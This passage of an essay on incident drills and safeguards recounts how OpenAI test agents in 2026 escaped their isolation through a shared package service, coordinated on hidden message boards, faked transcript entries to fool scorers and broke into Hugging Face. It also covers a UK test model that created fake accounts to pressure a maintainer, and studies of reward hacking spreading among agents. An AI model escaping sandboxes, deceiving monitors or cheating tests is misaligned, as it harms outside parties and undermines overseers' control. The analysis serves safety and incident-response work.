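The UK had also rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak, MERS, in Exercise Alice in February 2016. The exercise raised questions about contact tracing and quarantine, but the government did not build the capacity to do either on a large scale. By June 2020, it had fully acted on only eight of the 22 lessons from Cygnus. In October 2019, Johns Hopkins University and its partners held an exercise in New York on a new coronavirus, yet the United States went on to have one of the highest death tolls in the world. The US government did not run that exercise, so it is not a close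 parallel, but it shows how easy it is to pick a pair of cases that supports either conclusion.

The South Korean case does support a narrower claim. The scenario did not name the virus, so the specialists had to practise identifying it, and they needed that skill a few weeks later.

### Breaking live software on purpose

Software companies can rehearse far more often than hospitals or governments. In fault injection, engineers deliberately cause a failure, such as a lost server or a slow network, and observe how the system responds. Netflix uses a program called Chaos Monkey to switch off randomly chosen servers in its live service. The program runs during working hours, when engineers are available to deal with any problems.

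In September 2014, Amazon had to restart part of its cloud at short notice to fix a security flaw. Netflix reported that this restarted 218 of the roughly 2,700 servers it used for one kind of database, and 22 failed to come back. Netflix's software detected and replaced those 22, and customers had no interruption. Netflix had often rehearsed the sudden loss of servers, though not a loss caused by this security flaw.

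Practice helped only partly when Facebook disappeared from the internet for about six hours on 4 October 2021. A maintenance command had disconnected the network that linked the company's data centres, and a bug had kept an auditing tool from blocking the command. Facebook had often practised losing a data centre or a whole region, but never this network. Engineers could not use many of their normal tools and had trouble getting physical access to the machines, which was unlike what they had practised. Restarting services once the network was back was more familiar, and the company said that its earlier drills helped staff do this gradually without overloading them.

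Measured benefits across many companies are harder to find. Gremlin reported in 2021 that teams that often ran fault injection experiments had more reliable services. But Gremlin sells tools for these experiments, and well-run teams may be more likely to run them.

Research on the causes of software failures gives a better reason to expect fault injection to help. In 2014, Ding Yuan and colleagues at the University of Toronto examined 198 failures in five widely used systems that store or process data on many machines. Forty-eight were catastrophic, meaning they affected most or all users. In 92 percent of these, the software detected a non-fatal error but handled it wrongly. About a third of the catastrophic failures came from trivial mistakes, such as error-handling code that did nothing or contained only a reminder to finish it later.

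A well-known error can therefore lead to an outage that unfolds in a way nobody predicted. Error-handling code seldom runs in normal use, so its faults can stay hidden for years. Fault injection makes this code run. Yuan and colleagues judged that simple tests of error-handling code could have revealed the fault behind 58 percent of the catastrophic failures.

These figures come from failures that users reported in five open-source systems, and other software may differ. They also concern how programs, not people, respond to errors. A team that has fixed its error-handling code still needs to practise the decisions it would face when that code fails.

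### How drills mislead

In the summer of 2002, the US military held Millennium Challenge, a war game that cost about $250 million and involved some 13,500 people. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the opposing side. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so the American side could not intercept them, and he attacked first, with missiles and small boats. In the simulation, the attack sank 16 American ships, including an aircraft carrier.

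The organisers restored the ships and continued. They also restricted Van Riper's forces, for example by ordering them to leave some air defences exposed, and he gave up his command in protest. The military later acknowledged in its own report that these limits had in effect scripted an American victory.

The organisers had a good reason to restore the ships. Thousands of real troops were waiting to practise the later stages, and ending the exercise after the first attack would have wasted their time. The organisers also argued that the simulation had made the ships unrealistically vulnerable. But an exercise with a fixed ending can't test whether a plan works, and Van Riper feared that the military would use this one as proof that its new methods worked. An organisation that restarts a drill so that people can practise the later steps should still record and report the first result as a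 failure.

Most misleading drills are less dramatic. If a company always holds them on a weekday morning with its best engineers present, it doesn't learn how it would respond on a Sunday night. If managers use drills to judge individual staff, people will want easy scenarios. And if nobody fixes the problems a drill reveals, as happened after Cygnus, the organisation still has the same weaknesses despite its record of practice.

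Staff may also mistake a real emergency for a drill. On 11 September 2001, American air defence staff were taking part in an exercise, and when the first report of a hijacking came in, some asked whether it was real. The official commission concluded that the exercise had not slowed the response, and may have sped it up because more staff were on duty. Even so, staff in a drill need an agreed phrase that means "this is real".

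### Running a drill

The evidence on pilots, hospitals and software suggests the following procedure.

1. **Hide the scenario.** Someone outside the team should write it, preferably using an incident from another organisation. The first symptoms should fit several causes, so that responders have to investigate. They can know that drills take place, but not when the next one is or what it contains.
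2. **Remove a key person or tool.** Ask the most experienced engineer to stay silent, or block the usual login system or chat channel. Facebook's engineers lost many of their tools in 2021, as OpenAI's did in December 2024.
3. **Time each step.** An observer should record when the simulated harm began, when an alarm appeared, when someone read it, when someone decided to act and when the harm stopped.
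4. **Pull the real switch.** Use it on the live system if that is safe, or otherwise on a full-size copy. Then check independent records to confirm that everything stopped.
5. **Repeat the drill after making fixes.** Use a different scenario, because people who do better on the same one may simply remember it.

A live drill can cause the kind of harm it is meant to prevent, as the safety test at Chernobyl did. Before starting, the organisers should limit how much of the system the drill can affect, check that they can undo its effects, write down the conditions for ending it early, and name someone who can end it without asking permission.

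Timing each step shows which part of the response to improve. These figures are illustrative:

| Step | First drill | Second drill |
|---|---|---|
| Harm begins until an alarm appears | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Alarm appears until someone reads it | 4 minutes | 1 minute |
| Someone reads it until someone decides to stop the system | 14 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Decision until the harm stops | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
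| **Response time** | **23 minutes** | **8 minutes** |

In the first drill, a faster kill switch could have saved at most two minutes. Most of the delay came from the decision, perhaps because the engineer on duty was looking for a manager. Authorising that engineer to stop the system would take almost no effort. If staff knew that a drill was coming, they probably read the alarm and decided faster than they would in a real failure, so the organisation should not rely on those times.

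A run of successful drills, like any short record of clean tests, is weak evidence of reliability. Drills are useful mainly for revealing weaknesses, so if one reveals none, the next should be harder.

Two teams that test the same safeguards separately can also estimate how many weaknesses both have missed. Suppose one team finds 12 weaknesses, the other finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second team found half of the weaknesses on the first team's list, so its 10 are probably about half of the total, which would be 20. Together the teams have found 16, so about four remain. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake similarly, by marking some and counting how many of them turn up in a later catch. For safeguards the estimate is usually too low, because both teams tend to miss the same weaknesses.

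### Planning for AI incidents

Planning for AI emergencies has concentrated on loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) defines this as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. A 2025 RAND report by Somani and colleagues defines it more broadly, as any case in which human oversight fails to constrain a general-purpose AI and this leads to unintended and potentially catastrophic results. According to Gruetzemacher, RAND's framework emphasises organisations' readiness and coordination among the many groups that would have to respond.

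The definition of loss of control matters because it determines when an emergency plan takes effect. In a playbook from Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) warn that without a workable definition, people may raise false alarms or miss early signs. They therefore distinguish three degrees of severity. A deviation causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent, as in human extinction.

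Much of the playbook is about prevention, especially limiting where an AI system runs, what resources it can reach and what it has permission to do. It also calls for emergency response plans that are easy to carry out. These limits also help in a response, because staff can use a list of everything an agent can reach to see what they may need to cut off.

For accidental loss of control, such as many agents interacting too fast for people to follow, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers that staff can quickly reset. If an AI system is deliberately working against people, he recommends increasingly severe measures that stay in place until someone has verified that the threat is gone. Lifting them too early could let hidden copies of the system restart.

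This distinction makes sense, but responders may not know at first which case they face. An agent that keeps working after a stop request might have misunderstood the request or might be resisting it. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside his framework and says the response should still work if both are poor. A drill could test this by giving responders evidence that fits both explanations and checking whether they wait for certainty before containing the agent.

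Public documents also don't make clear who would make the decision. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) used AI developers' published safety frameworks and other public sources to model a typical company that uses AI agents internally. The documents described monitoring and access controls in some detail and named someone who could expand an AI system's use, but they named nobody with the authority to pause, restrict or reroute it. Companies may have assigned this authority without publishing it, and a late-night drill would show whether the staff on duty know who holds it.

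Monitoring that can take 30 minutes may be too slow for agents, according to the same analysis. An agent that acts every five seconds would take 360 actions in that time. A drill should therefore count the actions an agent takes before it stops, as well as the minutes.

Governments have held a few exercises on AI. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, ran two tabletop exercises with AI companies in 2024 and used them to write a guide to sharing information, published in January 2025. The exercises covered only part of the problem, attacks on AI systems and failures of their security. RAND has also run tabletop exercises in which participants play senior American officials. In one, they had to respond to damaging cyberattacks before they knew whether a foreign government or uncontrolled AI agents were responsible.

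AI developers have published few details of their drills. In its 2024 safety policy, Anthropic promised exercises for incidents such as a stolen model or a need to pause training. OpenAI adopted new response rules after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, as the next section describes. Such promises and rules are only written plans until staff have tried to carry them out. Outsiders would learn much more if developers published how long each step of a drill took and what went wrong.

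A developer could start with a harmless program that imitates a runaway agent. The program might spend play money, start a second copy of itself and ignore the first request to stop, while staff try to find and halt everything it has started. This would test the alarms, the people and the off switch without putting real data at risk. But the program would follow a script, and a real agent might look for a way around each obstacle. In later drills, a person or an AI model could choose the program's moves, within limits that protect the real system. If the program gets past the safeguards, the organisers should record how it did so before they restart the drill.

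## How the safeguards performed when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The incident tested most of the general safeguards within a few weeks. OpenAI published a technical report on it on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by researchers at the independent research organisations METR and Redwood Research, came out the same day and describes what the agents did and why.

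The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use security flaws in software. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them, each meant to work alone and without internet access. About 95 percent of those that joined the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and some of these were probably impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat and asked one another for help. They seem to have broken into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored.

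| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training begin leaving notes for one another in a shared service that supplies software packages |
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet, and an internal team notices both the notes and the forbidden access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, which staff trace to ExploitGym; they let the test continue |
| 4–6 July | The agents' heavy use knocks out the package service; staff find that agents had taken control of it, and rebuild it |
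| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which locks them out on the 13th |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI's staff to start stopping the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI blocks the test completely and discovers the link to Hugging Face |
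| 23 July | Staff report that they have shut down all work using the research model's family |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it |
| 29 July | Staff find and shut down one more version from the same family |

Once the agents could run commands on one Hugging Face machine, they needed less than 13 hours to gain administrator access across several groups of machines.

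### Isolation that depended on one shared service

Each agent had a separate environment, but all of them could reach the package service, which had access to the internet. The agents used the service both to make contact with each other and to get out. A weakness in that one service could therefore defeat every agent's isolation at once, which is known as a common-cause failure.

OpenAI stresses that the agents used previously unknown flaws in the service. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, Horatau (2026), a security engineer, is unimpressed by this and calls the incident a familiar failure to separate systems. Horatau points out that web browsers have long been designed on the assumption that someone will break out of their isolated environments. Horatau's argument is stronger, because unknown flaws are the reason for having several layers of protection, and OpenAI was testing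 a model's ability to find such flaws.

OpenAI had also deliberately switched off other safeguards. ExploitGym measures a model's full ability, so OpenAI ran it without the filters that block dangerous requests in its products. The agents also lacked the products' standing instructions and the second model that reviews risky commands. In preliminary experiments after the incident, restoring the standing instructions and software of OpenAI's coding product reduced the agents' tendency to break into forbidden systems by more than 99 percent. The reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked.

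Switching off the filters made sense for the test, but it meant relying on isolation for protection that several safeguards would normally provide. OpenAI says it had balanced security against usefulness based on how it understood the threat at the time.

### Alerts that did not stop the test

On 27 June, the monitoring tool detected an agent scanning OpenAI's internal network. The staff who investigated concluded, correctly, that agents in ExploitGym were using the package service to exchange messages and to reach other machines. The staff on call then advised that the test didn't need to be stopped.

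Their decision is easier to understand because an agent in a hacking test is supposed to look for weaknesses, so behaviour that would be alarming elsewhere can seem normal. But pausing an internal test would not have inconvenienced customers, so even fairly weak evidence should have been enough to justify a pause.

The information also failed to reach the right people. An internal team had seen the notes in May, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know in early July how significant the message board was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response, but notes that it is judging with hindsight. That caveat is fair, because its report doesn't show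 how many other alerts staff were handling. However, staff had investigated this alert and understood much of what was happening, so it had not just been overlooked among the others.

OpenAI already had software that monitored agents' written reasoning, but used it mainly on internal coding work and not on research tests like this one. OpenAI detected nothing suspicious during the break-in. On 17 July, after reading Hugging Face's announcement, it contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

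### A clean-up that left the behaviour in place

The early July clean-up was thorough in some ways. Staff took the package service offline, kept a copy of its storage for investigators, cancelled the agents' credentials and started a fresh copy of the service. They also blocked the route agents had used to take control of it and reported the flaw to the service's developer.

Agents were back on the internet less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, having found another way out and another way to leave messages. OpenAI had mostly built defences against the methods it had just discovered, much as Knight Capital did after its error in 2011. A general safeguard would have been to give the agents no shared service with an outside connection. OpenAI did this later in July by removing the service from that research environment.

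Wiping the service also could not undo what the research model had learned. Part of its training happened while agents could use the first message board. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating or for using improvised channels, and that this probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to them later. The wipe successfully rolled back the software, but to remove the behaviour from the model, OpenAI would have had to retrain it or go back to a version from before it learned this.

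### Stopping the agents

On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03 UTC and staff began stopping the test at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. In that time, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets belonging to OpenAI, gained full control of one of its machines and created a new administrator account. In a separate test run the same day, agents based on a different unreleased model found material the earlier attack had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the package service.

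The shutdown was late and hard to complete. It took until 20 July to block new runs of ExploitGym. On 23 July staff reported that all work using the research model's family had ended, but on 29 July they found another version still in use. It handled little traffic, which may be why they missed it. A full list of running models would have let them check the shutdown more quickly.

The attack had already shrunk once, at about 01:30 on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that an AI analysis had identified as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended them, but could not find out which. Unless OpenAI can identify the cause, it should not count this as a success for any safeguard.

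OpenAI responded much better once it understood what it was facing. In the first hours of 20 July, staff removed 22 administrator accounts created by agents and closed 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages. Staff also found credentials for Hugging Face among the agents' files and warned the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after an intrusion into its own systems, so the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced the link the next day.

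### How Hugging Face detected the intrusion and recovered

Hugging Face's defences also worked late, but earlier than OpenAI's. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its anomaly monitoring uses an AI model to sort signals from its security software, and a combination of these signals revealed the intrusion. The company locked the agents out about 46 hours after they first ran a command on one of its machines.

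A fuller report that Hugging Face published on 27 July, summarised in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, is less flattering. Several security tools produced signals during the attack, but nobody raised the priority of those signals, so they did not give a clear picture of the attack in time. An old set-up error had also given one shared account far more access than it should have had. Much of the intrusion took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day.

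Hugging Face's staff then asked commercial AI models to help analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that they ran on their own machines, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, advises companies to test such a model before they need one.

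SANS also reports that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. The agents had left pieces of test code on many machines, and staff could not tell these from programs that hide an intruder. Rebuilding a machine removes both, so it is a good general safeguard when nobody knows exactly what an intruder changed. Replacing stolen credentials made the old ones useless. But the agents had copied private source code and test solutions, and no clean-up could make that information secret again. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered its public models and datasets.

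### What the outside investigators found

Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board, which carried more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Among 533 agents that had been using the board for some time before the attack, more than 90 percent joined in. Agents often recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but reasoned that it would help the group. A discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong quotes one agent that judged the activity malicious and refused to take part. Such refusals were too rare to protect Hugging Face, as expected when most agents are copies of the same model.

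The investigators also found that about 7 percent of the agents' transcripts contained false entries, which showed a different command from the one that had run. The examples they found were small experiments meant to fool the test's automatic scorer, not human investigators. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its scorers or monitors read. That is hard to reconcile with the investigators' finding, because OpenAI supplied the transcripts that contained the false entries. Until someone resolves this, staff should check an agent's transcript against network and account records that the agent cannot change.

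OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first messages in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response or its planned remedies. They spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They warn that these agents made mistakes and might have described the attackers too charitably.

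OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. A commenter on LessWrong called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that official plane crash investigators have. Wijk and colleagues think the arrangement set a good precedent, because OpenAI gave them access early and provided more data when they asked. The investigation of the agents was unusually open, but it can't show whether OpenAI has fixed the safeguards that failed.

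### What OpenAI is changing

OpenAI is extending its monitoring of agents' reasoning to research training and tests, and aims to cover every model that can use tools. The system should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The most serious alerts go at any hour to someone on duty who can end the experiment. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In August, it was also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds quickly.

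The pause rule is an improvement because it makes stopping the default when staff are unsure. If staff had met both time limits on 19 July, they would have paused the test within about an hour instead of five and a half hours. The rule might not have led to a pause after the 27 June alert, because the staff on call knew what the agents were doing and thought it acceptable, so they might have called the alert false. OpenAI plans to define which behaviours require escalation and who may pause or restart a test. If the definition covers any unauthorised communication between agents, staff will find it harder to dismiss such an alert.

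Even an hour may be too long in some cases. Hugging Face's reconstructed log contains 7,677 actions for 11 July, an average of about one every 11 seconds, or 320 an hour. The time limits also exclude the time the monitor needs to recognise that something is wrong.

Other changes should make a breakout less likely. OpenAI will run high-risk agents behind two independent layers of network controls, with no route to the internet, even through another service. It also plans to use its own models to look for weaknesses regularly and is building a tool that can stop every test of a given type at once.

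CyberScoop reports that OpenAI considers the incident as much a failure of alignment as of security, meaning that the models did not pursue what their developers intended. OpenAI is therefore changing its training to discourage cheating and unauthorised access. This may make another incident less likely, but the isolation should be strong enough to hold even if the training fails.

### Whether the new monitoring would have caught it

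OpenAI says that if its present monitoring of agents' reasoning had been running, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning and seemed uninterested in altering it. They also began using the new message board about 60 hours before they first obtained internal data from Hugging Face, so the monitor could have taken roughly a day and a half to detect the activity and still given a day's warning.

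It would also have had many chances. More than 50 agents were posting within a few hours of the main board's first message. If the monitor had independently flagged each of 50 agents with a probability of only 5 percent, the chance of at least one alert would have been

1 − 0.95⁵⁰,

or about 92 percent. Copies of one model are not fully independent, so the real chance could be lower, but the monitor did not need to be very accurate to catch something.

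The claim is still a judgement made with hindsight. OpenAI expanded the system after the incident, and it acknowledges that hindsight had improved its searches for this kind of behaviour. Success on an incident the designers have already studied is weak evidence that the system would catch an unfamiliar one. OpenAI's report also gives no false alarm rate. Many harmless agents will write about breaking into things during a hacking test, and a monitor that flags them all would be little help to the person on duty.

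Staff had received an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and let the test continue, so an alert alone would not have been enough. To support its claim, OpenAI would need to show that the monitor can recognise unfamiliar misbehaviour without too many false alarms, and that staff now stop a test when it raises an alert.

### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a smaller incident in the same month. During a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

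The test ran with internet access and without the model's cybersecurity safeguards. This agent could reach other organisations from the start, whereas OpenAI's agents first had to get past their isolation. One of the remaining safeguards was that a maintainer normally has to approve outside code before it is added to a project. The agent tried to influence the maintainer, who had no part in the test.

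OpenAI's agents took actions that they had recognised as out of bounds, so a test's designers cannot rely on a model's understanding of the limits to protect people outside the test. Designers need to block access to real targets unless the test requires that access.

### Whether either failure was unanticipated

The Hugging Face attack was unanticipated in the sense that there is no sign anyone at OpenAI had a plan for hundreds of agents organising themselves to break into another company. One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "absolutely wild" and a major warning shot. OpenAI describes it as a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other agents away from their goals.

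The parts of the incident were much less surprising than the whole. OpenAI had built its network controls to prevent unauthorised internet access, and researchers had known for years that models cheat on tests. ExploitGym's creators had estimated that 30 to 40 percent of its targets could not be broken into in the intended way. Communication between the agents was new in the spring, but at least two groups of OpenAI staff had seen it by the end of June. As in Hecht's software data, milder failures came before the severe one.

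By July, the incident was closer to Fukushima than to a failure nobody could have foreseen. A specific warning had reached people who could have recommended a pause, and they advised against pausing. Better general safeguards would still have helped, especially stronger isolation and a rule to stop when in doubt. But OpenAI also needed a way for staff who noticed something odd in May to tell the people deciding in July whether to restart the tests.

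The break-in was a familiar type of event for Hugging Face, although the intruder was new. The company wrote that the industry had been forecasting attacks by AI agents. Its existing methods of detecting an intruder, cutting off access and rebuilding machines worked without anyone knowing who was responsible.

The British incident is harder to classify. Giving a hacking agent internet access obviously risks an attack on a real target, so the institute could have prepared for that. The fake accounts may well have been unforeseen, but blocking the agent's access to the real project would have prevented them too.

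## Which safeguards keep up with fast, irreversible agents

On 19 July, more than five hours passed between the alert at OpenAI and the first attempt to stop the agents. The harm that such a delay allows depends on how fast the agents work, how often their actions do permanent damage, and how many agents are running. On average,

irreversible harms before the stop = actions per minute × share of actions that are harmful and irreversible × response time in minutes × number of copies.

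Suppose an agent goes wrong and takes 20 actions a minute, 5 percent of them harmful and irreversible. Staff need 10 minutes to detect the problem, 30 to decide what to do and 2 to stop the agent, so the response time is 42 minutes. By then the agent has taken 840 actions, 42 of them harmful and irreversible. If 100 copies go wrong in the same way at the same time, they take 4,200 harmful, irreversible actions.

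The formula counts harms without weighing them. One published password may matter more than 42 mistaken emails.

### What each remedy changes

The table applies several remedies to this example, one at a time except where it says otherwise.

| Remedy | Response time | Harms from one agent | Harms from 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 minutes | 42 | 4,200 |
| Detection in 1 minute | 33 minutes | 33 | 3,300 |
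| Automatic stop, with no decision time | 12 minutes | 12 | 1,200 |
| Automatic stop and detection in 1 minute | 3 minutes | 3 | 300 |
| Permissions that cut the harmful share to 0.5% | 42 minutes | 4 | 420 |
| Cap of five irreversible actions an hour for each agent | 42 minutes | 5 | 500 |
| Cap of five an hour that all copies share | 42 minutes | 5 | 5 |

Automatic stopping helps more than faster detection here because deciding whether to stop the agent takes the longest. Removing that decision prevents 30 harms per agent, but it also means every false alarm stops the agent. If each harm costs $100 and each false stop costs $50 in lost work, automatic stopping is worthwhile as long as it causes fewer than 60 false stops for each real one.

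An hourly cap on irreversible actions limits harm even if nobody notices anything wrong, but the harm can add up for as long as the fault lasts. Over a day, a shared cap of five an hour allows up to 120 harmful actions. The cap should apply to any 60-minute period, because if the count restarts on the hour, an agent can take five irreversible actions at 9:59 and five more at 10:00.

Many irreversible actions are legitimate, so caps can block useful work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8 percent of agents' actions are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At 20 actions a minute, one agent would take about 10 irreversible actions an hour and 100 copies would take about 960, so a shared cap of five would block nearly all of this work. A company would do better to set a separate cap for each kind of action, with a high cap for routine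 emails, a low one for large payments, and a cap of zero for deleting a live database.

### How the five safeguards compare

The next table gives judgments of how well each general safeguard works given the four features that set agents apart. Judgments in italics are based on logic or analogy with other systems, while the rest are based at least partly on tests or incidents involving AI agents.

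| Safeguard | Speed | Irreversible actions | Parallel copies | Finding ways around obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged rollout | *Helps, because few agents run at first* | *Limits the number, but one may be enough* | Weak if agents copy one another | Weak if the first group meets no obstacles |
| Anomaly monitoring | Helps if it checks actions before they run | Too late if it reads them afterwards | *More chances to notice, but a shared blind spot* | Weaker if agents can hide their reasoning |
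| Kill switch | Too slow if a person has to decide | *Prevents only further harm* | Works if it reaches every copy | Works if agents cannot tamper with it |
| Rollback | *Still works, with more to undo* | *No help, by definition* | *May erase other agents' work* | Works if agents cannot reach the backups |
| Drill | *Shortens the decision, but people still need minutes* | *No direct help* | *Can reveal copies that staff would miss* | *Weak if the drill follows a script* |

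The value of monitoring depends on when it acts. Claude Code's monitor reviews a command before it runs, so a blocked command does no harm. If such a check caught 89 percent of harmful actions, as Anthropic's did in its experiment with paid testers, the 42 harms would fall to about 5 with no change in response time. But the same agent may repeat a harmful action that the monitor always misses, in which case the check would prevent none of the harms.

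OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, describes a test of how agents respond to obstacles. The test began just after an agent had met a barrier, such as an access error. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack, looked for a way around the barrier in 64 percent of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19 percent. Most of the situations had low stakes, and OpenAI ran the test without its other safeguards. A staged rollout would not reveal this behaviour if nothing blocked the agent, so testers should put barriers in its way on purpose.

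Rollback gets harder when many agents edit the same things. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) restored files from copies saved before an agent's edit. If someone else had changed the file since then, restoring the whole copy erased that person's work. Merging the versions worked when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but a person had to resolve overlapping edits. With 100 agents at work, later edits would be common.

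The verdicts on drills are the least certain, since they come almost entirely from hospitals, aviation and ordinary software.

### When agents copy one another

Many agents are much more likely to fail at once if copies fail together rather than separately. Suppose each of 100 copies has a 1 percent chance of failing on a given day, so that one fails per day on average in either case. The chance that more than five fail on a given day is below 0.1 percent if they fail independently, but if they always fail together, there is a 1 percent chance that all 100 do.

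Copies of one model share its flaws from the start, and agents can also pick up bad behaviour from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents, most of them running GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model. Each agent had to solve a programming problem that came with several tests, including a faulty one that correct code always failed. The rules forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and required agents to report any task they could not complete as specified. An agent counted as cheating if its code passed the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer the test expected.

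Seven percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, which labelled code that passed the tests as accepted. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

Rejecting cheats did not reliably prevent further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 34 percent of the agents who saw it then cheated. Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may treat an "accepted" label as permission, which would explain why copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance. The code also shows agents a method that works, however the code is labeled.

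In one experiment, 33 percent of team members cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and nobody had planted a cheat. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 single agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who were not given it. A change to an agent's instructions can therefore matter as much as a change to its software, and deserves a staged rollout too.

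Cheating could carry over to the next task. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, even though the record was now empty, compared with 32 percent of agents whose first record had also been empty. Most of that gap disappeared (39 against 32 percent) when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, so replacing agents between tasks may be an easy precaution.

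Vaid also built networks of 256 agents where each agent could see the code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over three further rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, the share stayed at 12 percent. But on a second problem, no agent cheated in any of 3,055 submissions, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

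Warnings work best early. In smaller teams with one cheater and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once the cheat had been accepted in the record, 82 percent still cheated after a warning.

All these tasks were programming problems that a model could fully pass only by cheating, so the incentive to copy cheats was unusually strong. Results also varied by model; Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than GPT-5.5, so one good result does not show that all of a developer's models will avoid copying cheats.

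Google DeepMind saw a similar spread among 100 agents working on mathematical proofs. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that one agent found it could make an unproven statement trivially true by changing the meaning of a theorem's symbols. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looked for useful techniques and found the fraudulent proofs.

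How much agents persuaded one another in the Hugging Face attack is less clear. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents probably found the message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. The board may have encouraged agents that were inclined to misbehave and had little effect on the others.

A staged rollout works less well when agents copy each other's cheats, because a small first group may never produce the first cheat. If each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting one, a first group of 20 has about a 2 percent chance of producing any. A full release to 1,000 agents has about a 63 percent chance, and the cheat can then spread to agents that would never have invented it. Agents that share a record also aren't independent trials, so for faults that spread, 100 agents in one team may provide little more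 evidence than a single trial. A company should therefore release changes to several separate teams and compare them.

Copying also weakens redundancy. Suppose two agents do the same task so that staff can compare their answers. If each independently cheats on 7 percent of tasks, they both cheat on about 0.5 percent of tasks. If both have seen an accepted cheat and each cheats on 94 percent of tasks, they both cheat on at least 88 percent and may give the same wrong answer. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see. Removing rejected cheats from the record might also help, but Vaid has not tested this.

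### Permissions and shared quotas

Limits that apply before an agent acts complement the general safeguards because they do not depend on anyone noticing a problem in time. The simplest is to give the agent only the permissions it needs. An agent that answers customers' questions about orders needs to read the order database but not delete it.

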